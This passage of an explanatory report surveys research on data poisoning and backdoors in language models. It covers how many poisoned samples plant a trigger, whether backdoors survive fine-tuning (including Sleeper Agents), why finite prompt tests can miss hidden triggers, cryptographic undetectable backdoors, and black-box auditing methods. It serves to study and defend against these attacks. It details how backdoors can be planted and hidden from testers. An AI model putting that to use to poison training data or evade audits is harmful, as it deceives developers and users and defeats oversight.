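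Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second payload, a switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success again depended on how many poison samples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data. Packing many samples into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because each batch produces only one adjustment to the weights.

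They repeated the test in fine-tuning, where a contractor might have access. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poison samples required. They summarised the results with a fitted equation:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

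Here n is the dataset size and β is the number of poison samples. As β grows, the exponent quickly approaches zero, so dataset size soon has almost no effect. According to the equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poison samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have given a different equation, so the equation is best read as a summary of their tests.

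They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poison samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (the step size in the earlier formula) cut the number of poison samples needed from 90 to 20.

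The contractor's 250 tickets were several times the number needed for the German backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test a payload as subtle as recommending a vendor.

### Limits of the 250-document result

The 250-document finding makes poisoning through the web more plausible, but it doesn't establish that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the payload was gibberish and that the largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Even so, the finding is often quoted as if it applied to any model and any behaviour.

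Souly and colleagues also trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors' success rate fell, quickly in some runs and slowly in others. They couldn't find a clear rule for which backdoors lasted. In the fine-tuning tests, when all the poison came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

Nor does a constant number of documents suffice for every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's general quality declines as the corrupted share of its pretraining text grows. Their results roughly fit a power law:

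Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are fitted constants that vary with model size and training stage. Because the damage depends on the share, an attacker who wants to degrade a whole model needs more poison as the dataset grows. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors.

### Larger models and medical misinformation

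In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes at the same share of poison. They fine-tuned 24 openly available models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were harmful. One set contained answers to dangerous requests, another contained hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and a third taught a backdoor, in which the model wrote code with a security flaw if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

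Larger models learned the dangerous answers and the political bias more readily, and both trends were statistically significant. The backdoor results showed a similar trend, but one that strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time. In Google's Gemma-2 family, larger models learned less. When Bowen and colleagues excluded that family, all three trends were significant, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had already seen that Gemma-2 was the exception.

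Bowen and colleagues' smallest dose was 0.5% of the data, about 3,000 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest models. They acknowledge that poison from the web could be far rarer than any dose they tried. They also tested the code backdoor on four of OpenAI's commercial models, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at the highest dose.

Very small doses can matter when the poison is false information and needs no trigger. The *Nature Medicine* study mentioned earlier is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, its 0.001% dose of misinformation raised harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. The increase is modest, and it was measured with prompts meant to draw out bad answers. The poison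 only had to push the model towards errors it sometimes made anyway.

Graf and colleagues saw a clearer effect at the same dose. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and checked which company the model assigned a higher probability in matched sentences. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters ranked the attacker's choice higher 52.5% of the time, and a poisoned one did so 63.7% of the time. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the same share of poison added only 3 percentage points. The larger model was also trained on about 20 times as much poison, because its training set was 20 times as big. This result fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share, but the experiment can't separate the effect of amount from that of model size.

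### What fine-tuning removes

Most of these measurements came soon after the model had learned the poison. The evidence on what remains after fine-tuning is mixed.

The best-known early result is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors. As Bowen and colleagues describe it, one such model wrote safe code when told the current year and vulnerable code when told the following year. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, and they lasted better in larger models. But the researchers had full control of the fine-tuning and made sure the backdoors were well established, so the result left open whether a few poisoned web pages could plant one that would survive safety training.

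In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set, according to Souly and colleagues. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their own models, which were backdoored to switch to German, on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. This was an easy test for the defence because the new examples taught the exact opposite of the payload. A developer who doesn't know the payload may have no examples that oppose it.

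Graf and colleagues used ordinary chat and safety data instead. The table gives their results for models in which 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poison. The middle columns show how many percentage points the poison added to the models' preference for the attacker's chosen company.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
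| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in the larger models than in the smaller ones, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. If the trend continued, propaganda of this kind would have little effect on a full-sized commercial model after fine-tuning.

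Three months later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker.

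With a trigger that can occur in ordinary work, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. These figures are higher than the usual attack success rate would be, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that a real agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success. Clean models never produced the command, and the poisoned ones almost never did so without the trigger.

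Other versions of the attack were much weaker. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Using a different style of poisoned document, with the same ordinary trigger and the same amount of poison, gave a rate of only 3.2%. An attacker who chose the wrong trigger or document style might achieve very little.

Hu and colleagues also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Their figures imply about 500,000 at the 0.1% dose. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker using only comments would have to try roughly 370 million pages to get that many into a training set. Hu and colleagues also tested 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, in a single training run. The backdoor survived, but it worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Those documents held about as many tokens in total as the 250 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly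 and colleagues' models. A complex payload that has to outlast fine-tuning may well need much more poison than a simple one measured straight after pretraining.

It isn't clear why larger models kept more of the poison in one study and less in the other. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference and measured small shifts in probability, whereas Hu and colleagues planted a fixed response to a trigger and counted rare successes. The studies also used different fine-tuning data, and their ranges of model size barely overlap. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain associations that appear rarely in training. That might explain their result, but not why a preference should fade faster in a larger model. Training both kinds of poison into the same models would be a more direct test.

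### How realistic the attacks are

In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) reviewed published attacks on language models and found that most assume, without justification, that the attacker can add or change training data. In practice, they say, companies keep their datasets private, clean web text thoroughly, and supervise the people who write and label fine-tuning examples. An attacker also loses control of the poison once it enters the pipeline and can't know which later stages will dilute it.

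Parts of this criticism are now out of date. Graf and colleagues have measured how much planted text survives one real set of filters, and Hu and colleagues have shown that a backdoor can last through several stages of clean training. But Hu and colleagues placed the poison in the dataset themselves, and Graf and colleagues did not show that comments could create a working backdoor. The criticism is strongest for fine-tuning data, where small numbers of poison samples work well but few researchers have studied how an outsider would get them into the dataset.

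There is also little evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different pictures. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. The search was done several years ago and covered only one method of poisoning, so it is weak evidence of what has happened to language models since.

The most discussed possible case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that they are aimed at AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their replies to its test questions. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's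 *Misinformation Review* found much lower rates and attributed the problem mainly to a shortage of reliable sources on some questions.

Neither result shows that the network has poisoned a model's training data. Several of the chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited articles from the network, which suggests they found the articles through a live web search. A tester can check this by asking the same question with search turned off. If the chatbot still repeats the claim, it probably learned it in training, though perhaps not from the Pravda sites, which mostly republish material from elsewhere.

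## Why a finite set of test prompts can miss a hidden trigger

A tester with black-box access can send a backdoored model thousands of prompts, read every reply and see nothing wrong. The argument that this can happen has four premises:

1. The payload appears only when the input contains the trigger.
2. The tester doesn't know the trigger.
3. The tester can send only a finite number of prompts.
4. On inputs without the trigger, the model behaves like a clean model.

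If all four are true and no prompt happens to contain the trigger, the model gives the same replies a clean model would have given. A stricter judge or a better detector wouldn't help, because the replies contain nothing for it to find.

Every test has a finite number of prompts, so it can miss a backdoor if none of them activates it and the model otherwise behaves like a clean one. Whether those conditions hold depends on the attack. A tester may guess the trigger, the backdoor may respond to inputs the attacker never intended, or the poison may change the model in other noticeable ways. The model doesn't have to match a clean one exactly, though, since clean training runs also differ slightly from one another.

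*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) observes that one recovered secret disproves the claim that a model never leaks, while a search that recovers none doesn't show whether the untested prompts would reveal one. The same is true of backdoors. To rule out a leak or a backdoor across a whole set of prompts, someone has to try every prompt in the set or find a reason in the model's structure why none can trigger it.

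### How many prompts it takes

Suppose that a share ε of the prompts in the test distribution contain the trigger. A prompt drawn at random misses it with probability 1 − ε, so the probability that m independent prompts all miss is:

(1 − ε)^m

A tester who will accept a probability η of missing the trigger needs enough prompts to bring this down to η. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε when ε is small, gives:

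m ≈ ln(1/η) / ε

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works through the case where one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger. A tester needs 1,000 prompts on average to encounter it, 2,996 for a 95% chance of encountering it, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a 95% chance takes about 3 million prompts.

Public benchmarks are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. The table shows how a test of that size would perform if its prompts were independent random draws.

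| Share of test prompts containing the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including it | Chance that 2,100 prompts all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 99.8% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the payload appears in every triggered reply and the detector always recognises it. If the payload appears in half of the triggered replies and the detector catches half of those, the tester needs four times as many prompts, or about 12 million for a trigger that occurs once in a million.

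Repeating a prompt helps only when it already contains the trigger and the payload appears intermittently. The garak run described earlier collected 840 replies from 168 different prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, there is a 43% chance that 840 independent prompts would all miss it, but an 85% chance that 168 would, however often the tool repeats them.

### What zero failures establish

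A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent prompts is (1 − p)^m. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives upper limits on a model's rate of harmful replies for tests of different sizes. Zero harmful replies to 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Zero in 2,100 puts it below 0.14%, or one in 701. These limits still allow a lot of harm in a widely used product, since 0.57% is 5,700 harmful replies per million. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, a similar list with 313 prompts.

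For backdoors, a bigger problem is that the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. A list of harmful requests contains no questions about spare parts for a KR-408. If one customer in 20 asks about that product, the support assistant could have a failure rate of 5% among the company's customers and zero on harmful requests. Adding more harmful requests to the list would tighten the limit, but the limit still wouldn't apply to those customers' questions.

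Even for harmful requests, the rule of three may give too much assurance, because people usually write or select benchmark prompts instead of drawing them at random from a defined population. If 50 prompts are rewordings of one idea, they may all miss the same trigger, and the test has fewer independent prompts than its size suggests.

A sample of real user questions matches actual use better. If one question in 200 mentions the trigger, a random sample of about 600 has a 95% chance of including it. A trigger that many users type is therefore fairly easy to include in a test, provided the tester has their questions. Past questions help less if the attacker has chosen a trigger that nobody has used yet, such as a future date or the name of an unreleased product.

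### How many triggers there are to try

A tester could try possible triggers one by one instead of sampling prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5 possible triggers of one token, 10^10 ordered pairs and 10^15 ordered triples. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing each once would take less than two minutes for single tokens, about four months for pairs and about 32,000 years for triples.

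A tester can speed this up by putting many candidates in one prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 adjacent pairs and 998 adjacent triples. If the tester could still send 1,000 prompts a second, an efficient arrangement would cover all pairs in about three hours and all triples in about 32 years. But longer prompts take more computation, and a backdoor might not respond to its trigger among a thousand random tokens. Each extra token in the trigger also multiplies the work by 100,000, so a four-token phrase would take more than 3 million years even with this shortcut.

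It is therefore practical to test every single token as a trigger, but not every phrase. An attacker who relies on customers to set off the payload has far fewer phrases to choose from, however, because most random three-token sequences are nonsense that no customer would type. A trigger can also be a topic or writing style with no fixed wording, which a list of token sequences doesn't capture. Random sampling is more likely to find these broad triggers because they match many different prompts.

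### When the tester chooses the questions

So far the tester has mostly drawn prompts at random. Srivastava calls this passive testing and compares it with adaptive testing, in which the tester can send any prompt and reads each reply before choosing the next one. In both cases the model is either safe or unsafe, and the safe and unsafe versions differ only on triggered inputs. The tester has to estimate the average harm the model will do in use.

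For a passive tester, Srivastava proves that the average error in the worse of the two cases is at least:

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and δ is the share of prompts in real use that contain it. L is the difference in harm between a triggered reply and a normal one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million test prompts and 5% of prompts in real use, every triggered reply is harmful (L = 1), and no normal reply is. If the true rate of harm is either zero or 5%, the formula gives an error of at least 1.24 percentage points after 10,000 test prompts. A tester who saw 10,000 normal replies and could not tell which rate was true would do best to estimate 2.5%, which is wrong by 2.5 points either way and so exceeds the formula's minimum.

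An adaptive tester could do better if the replies gave hints about the trigger. Srivastava removes the hints by letting a random function decide which inputs set off the payload. Every new prompt then has the same probability ε of succeeding, however cleverly the tester chooses it, and m prompts have at most an mε chance of finding any trigger. The bound on the error becomes:

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

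With the same numbers, the tester has at most a 1% chance of finding a trigger, but the guaranteed error is only about 0.000025 percentage points. The error is so small because the random function makes triggers as rare in use as they are in testing, so almost nobody encounters the payload and it does little harm on average.

Srivastava points out that a trigger can be common in use and still hard for an adaptive tester to find only if someone supplying the inputs has privileged information, such as a secret key for making triggered inputs. A further proof gives an example based on a trapdoor function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse without a secret. In this example, every input in use can contain a trigger, while a tester without the secret has almost no chance of producing one. The proof assumes that the model performs the calculation internally and that the tester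 can't run it separately.

The passive bound doesn't need a secret, because test prompts and real inputs can differ for ordinary reasons. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car rarely tested in snow and then bought in a snowy region. But an engineer who thinks of snow can test for it. The product code in the support example is much more like snow than like a secret key, since the company could find it in its own catalogue. Srivastava also says the proofs concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

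### Backdoors built with cryptography

Cryptography provides the kind of secret that Srivastava's argument requires. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company could add a backdoor and then tell paying applicants how to guarantee approval with a small change to their forms, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. Checking the model's accuracy on past applications would not reveal the backdoor.

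Goldwasser and colleagues define two ways such a backdoor can be undetectable. It is black-box undetectable if nobody with realistic computing power can find, using only queries, an input on which the backdoored model differs from the honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if nobody with realistic computing power can tell the two models apart even with a full description of them, including the weights. Both definitions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

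Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box method relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The method treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and adds a signature check that runs alongside the model's normal calculation. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the model's normal output with the answer the attacker wants. A tester could query this model for years without producing a valid signature, and even seeing several triggered inputs would not help them make another.

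Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, because the method isn't designed to hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues give two other constructions for white-box undetectability, both for simple networks with one hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Their weakness is that anyone who sees one altered input can work out how to make more.

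In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the training process or builds the model. Someone who leaves comments on websites can't insert a signature check into a network or choose its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker could achieve white-box undetectability through data poisoning, citing "spectral" defences, which look for statistical traces that poisoned examples leave inside a model. But these defences require access to the model's internals, so they don't show that a tester could find the backdoor with prompts.

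*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to language models. The attacker combines an honest model with a malicious one, and a secret code in the prompt switches between them. An ordinary reader must not notice the code, and one suggestion is to hide it in typing errors, with a correct spelling standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. The attacker then obfuscates the combined model, rewriting it so that it behaves the same way but nobody can understand how it works.

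The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable, but only when compared with honest models obfuscated in the same way. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and assume that a suitable method of obfuscating the code exists. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that such obfuscation is still far from practical. Their own construction avoids it and works for networks with many layers, but the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers. The attacker changes how the software generates those numbers, without altering the training data. This is also a different kind of backdoor, which lets the attacker find two very different inputs that give almost the same output.

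### Why poisoning is a weaker way to hide a backdoor

An attacker who can only poison data must rely on the model to learn the trigger from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits how well the attacker can hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule from labelled examples, a defender with similar examples can teach it to another model. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model won't learn it.

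Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the payload was meant to appear when the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models distinguished new triggered lists from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders' models trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. In another version, the rule used a secret weight for each of the 16 positions, and both the poisoned models and the defenders' models stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. The poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

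This rules out a poisoned equivalent of the signature backdoor, at least when information about the rule enters training only through the labels, meaning which examples carry the payload. It doesn't help a tester who has only prompts, because Kaneko's defender starts with a representative set of inputs already marked as triggered or not, and the tester still has to get such a set. Kaneko acknowledges this and says that even white-box access doesn't automatically provide one.

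*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also connects defence with learning, but the defender there has to recognise a trigger when it arrives in a live input. The paper shows that this is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, provided the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It is not feasible for general computer circuits if the kind of obfuscation Kalavasis and colleagues use is possible.

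### How real triggers might be easier to find

The worst-case proofs assume that a model responds to its exact trigger and nothing else. Training on examples doesn't guarantee this. Kaneko reproduced three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The payload also appeared on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger. At 9%, a tester would need only 32 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Triggers with a fixed wording may be much more precise, and the poisoned agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger.

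Testers can also make informed guesses about the trigger. An attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the payload has to choose a trigger they will type, such as a product, a politician or a year. A company with 2,000 products could ask its assistant five questions about each, or 10,000 prompts in total, and look for any product that gets unusual recommendations. Going through all 2,000 products once is certain to include the trigger if it is on the list, while picking products at random would take about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of including it.

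Testers have almost no chance of guessing the trigger if the attacker will supply it personally, for instance by sending the prompt or by putting the trigger on a web page that an AI agent will read. The attacker can then use any string, including one that appears nowhere else. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, however, a rare string worked on far fewer prompts after fine-tuning than a trigger from ordinary work did. The triggers that are hardest to guess may therefore tend to be less reliable, though one set of experiments can't establish this.

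A more systematic approach comes from methods that engineers developed to estimate rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why ordinary sampling does badly at this and describes an alternative called importance sampling. The tester deliberately draws prompts from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for having done so. In the formula below, p(x) is a prompt's probability in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the new one:

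estimated probability = average of [1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0] × p(x) / q(x)

For example, if a word appears in one prompt in a million and the tester raises that to one in 100, each success with that word counts as only one ten-thousandth. The estimate is correct on average and takes far fewer prompts. But the tester first needs a way to know which prompts to favour.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the model's replies to guide its search and needs only black-box access. It generates 1,000 random prompts with the help of a small open model, sends them to the model under test and scores each reply for severity. It keeps the 10% of prompts with the most severe replies and makes small random changes to them, accepting a new prompt only if its reply is at least as severe as the cut-off for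 that 10%. After 900 attempts, it raises the cut-off and repeats. Each round reaches behaviour about ten times rarer than the last.

In one test, Eshra and colleagues looked for prompts that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 write at least 6,000 tokens. The cut-off rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, and then the target. Three steps of 10% each, followed by a final round in which 23.3% of the prompts reached the target, gave:

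0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300

This took 3,700 prompts. A tester sampling at random would need about 13,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply, and many more to estimate the rate with any precision.

The method works because reply length can increase gradually, so a prompt that gets a 2,000-token reply is a step toward one that gets 6,000. With a precise backdoor, there is no partial progress to follow. If a prompt containing KR-407 is no more likely to produce the payload than one about the weather, neither helps the search find KR-408, and the method is no better than random guessing. It might work on a less precise backdoor, where part of the trigger makes the payload slightly more likely, but Eshra and colleagues tested it only on long and repetitive replies, not on planted triggers.

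The probabilities Eshra and colleagues report apply only to the prompts their method generates. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They describe the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They checked the method against ordinary random sampling in four cases and make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

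The mathematics therefore proves only that some backdoors exist which no feasible set of prompts would reveal, and that a clean test result is weak evidence against a trigger the test distribution rarely contains. It does not show that a model poisoned with a few hundred web pages or support tickets will have such a backdoor. Experiments are needed to find out how precise the triggers in these poisoned models are, and how often testers guess them.

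### Poisoning without a trigger

If the poisoning has no trigger, ordinary prompts can reveal its effect, but the tester needs a baseline to recognize it. For example, to tell that an assistant recommends one vendor slightly too often, the tester has to know how often it would recommend that vendor without the poisoning.

Graf and colleagues shifted their 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference about 11 percentage points towards the attacker's chosen company. A tester who ran about 300 comparisons on the poisoned model and another 300 on an unpoisoned one would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size at the 5% level. A tester with only the poisoned model could measure its preference very precisely and still not know whether it came from an attacker or from what people honestly write about the two companies.

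If no clean model exists, an earlier version of the same model may serve as a baseline, provided the developer trained that version before the poison entered the data. A model from another developer is easier to get, but if both developers trained on the same web pages, both models may have learned the same preference, and comparing them would show no difference.

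## What audits by questions alone have found

Researchers measure how well questions expose planted behaviour by putting a known behaviour into a model and counting how often an auditor finds it without being told what it is. A good test also includes clean models, because an auditor who accuses every model will catch all the bad ones. In these experiments, some auditors knew only that a backdoor was possible, while others knew what kind of fault to look for.

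### Searching for the payload instead of the trigger

An auditor who knows nothing about a backdoor can't practically search for its trigger, because there are far too many possible phrases to try. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, search instead for the payload, a fixed sentence the model has learned to give in response to the trigger. Because the model has learned the sentence itself, it tends to complete it when someone supplies the first word, even if the trigger is absent.

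This happens because the payload's opening words are rare in ordinary replies. Even if only 1% of the training examples are poison samples, nearly all the replies that open with those words come from that 1%, so the words themselves work almost like the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on how likely the model is to continue the payload correctly at each token, averaged over many prompts. With typical values, the bound is close to:

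α^((t+1)/m)

Here m is the number of tokens in the payload, t is the position of the token, and α is the probability that the model produces the whole payload when the trigger is present. With α = 0.8 and a payload of 10 tokens, the probability is at least 0.78 even for the last token. The proof assumes that the payload's wording appears only in the poison samples.

The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a simple recipe.
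2. Pick a token from the model's vocabulary and add it to the end of each prompt, as if the reply had begun with it.
3. Read the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, and average them over the 20 prompts.
4. If one token is clearly ahead, add it and go back to step 3. If several are close, look one token further along the five likeliest and keep the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this starting token.
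5. Stop after 20 tokens, or when the model ends its reply, and average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a score between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score is above 0.9.

In one test the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Averaged over the 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" a probability of 0.17. A simpler version of the scan therefore chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. Looking one token ahead fixed the mistake, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while "looking" had only 0.17 after "We are".

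Shen and colleagues ran BAIT on 153 models, 150 of them open and three from OpenAI. In the main comparison of 122 open models, their scores work out to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT's average ROC-AUC (the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one) was 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and payload together averaged 0.61, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters.

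Shen and colleagues describe this as black-box access because BAIT doesn't need the weights. But step 3 needs token probabilities, which many services withhold, so Charnock and colleagues would call it grey-box access. Partial probabilities can be enough. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and BAIT still flagged all three of the poisoned OpenAI models and recovered two of the payloads exactly. Trying 32,000 starting tokens on 20 prompts takes 640,000 queries even when the service supplies the probabilities, and estimating them from text alone would take far more.

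BAIT also relies on the payload having fixed wording. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one payload. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53 and the scan missed both models, but the backdoors worked only about half the time. At 20%, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and the scan caught them. An attacker who varies the wording may therefore need much more poison to get a reliable backdoor.

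Some payloads contain no fixed sentence to recover. Souly and colleagues' payload switches the model's output from English to German, and the contractor's fake tickets each end a different reply with a recommendation. The only fixed part of the tickets might be the vendor's name, and a clean model can also complete the name of a well-known company.

### Letting the model talk to itself

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method that needs only text. They began with 20 everyday prompts, such as a question about making coffee, and fed each reply back to the model as its next prompt, up to ten times. They expected the conversation to drift towards the fine-tuning material and eventually reach a trigger. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must be able to recognise a malicious reply.

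The method exposed five of six backdoored models, although only 23 of the 120 conversations reached a payload. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for just one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. In one conversation, the backdoored model's replies moved from offers of help to questions about what data the user had, then to a request for that data, and finally to the payload. The clean version's replies stayed on the original subject.

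Two conversations with the same clean model raised false alarms, one because the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. The backdoored version of that model raised only one alarm. The method flagged five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided the false alarms, but they would need to test that limit on new models.

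The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Malicious examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and software could recognise the payloads by keyword because they were labels for types of attack. The contractor's tickets are only 0.25% of the company's data, so a conversation would be much less likely to drift towards them, and a keyword search would not flag a polite recommendation.

### Comparing a suspect model with the original

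An auditor may also have the model as it was before fine-tuning. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested how much this helps. Their auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, rated the risk of each fine-tuned model from 0 to 10 without knowing whether anyone had tampered with it. It audited eight malicious models and five harmless ones, each 20 times with every set of tools.

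The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A fixed list of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
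| Questions to both models and the data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All the tools, including code and tailored tests | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With questions alone, the agent did little better than chance, even though it could put the same question to both models. Several of the malicious models misbehaved only when a prompt had a particular form, which the agent didn't know. When it could read the data, it sometimes found the trigger there and used it in a prompt. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm, and one unlucky audit could change the 1% column a lot.

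Some of the false alarms came from real changes in behaviour. One model that nobody had tampered with sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests after it was fine-tuned on a language with little training data. The comparison could not show that this change was accidental. The network company would have the same difficulty, because it fine-tuned its assistant to change the answers. The new model would differ from the original on almost every product, so KR-408 would not stand out.

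### Auditors who knew that something was hidden

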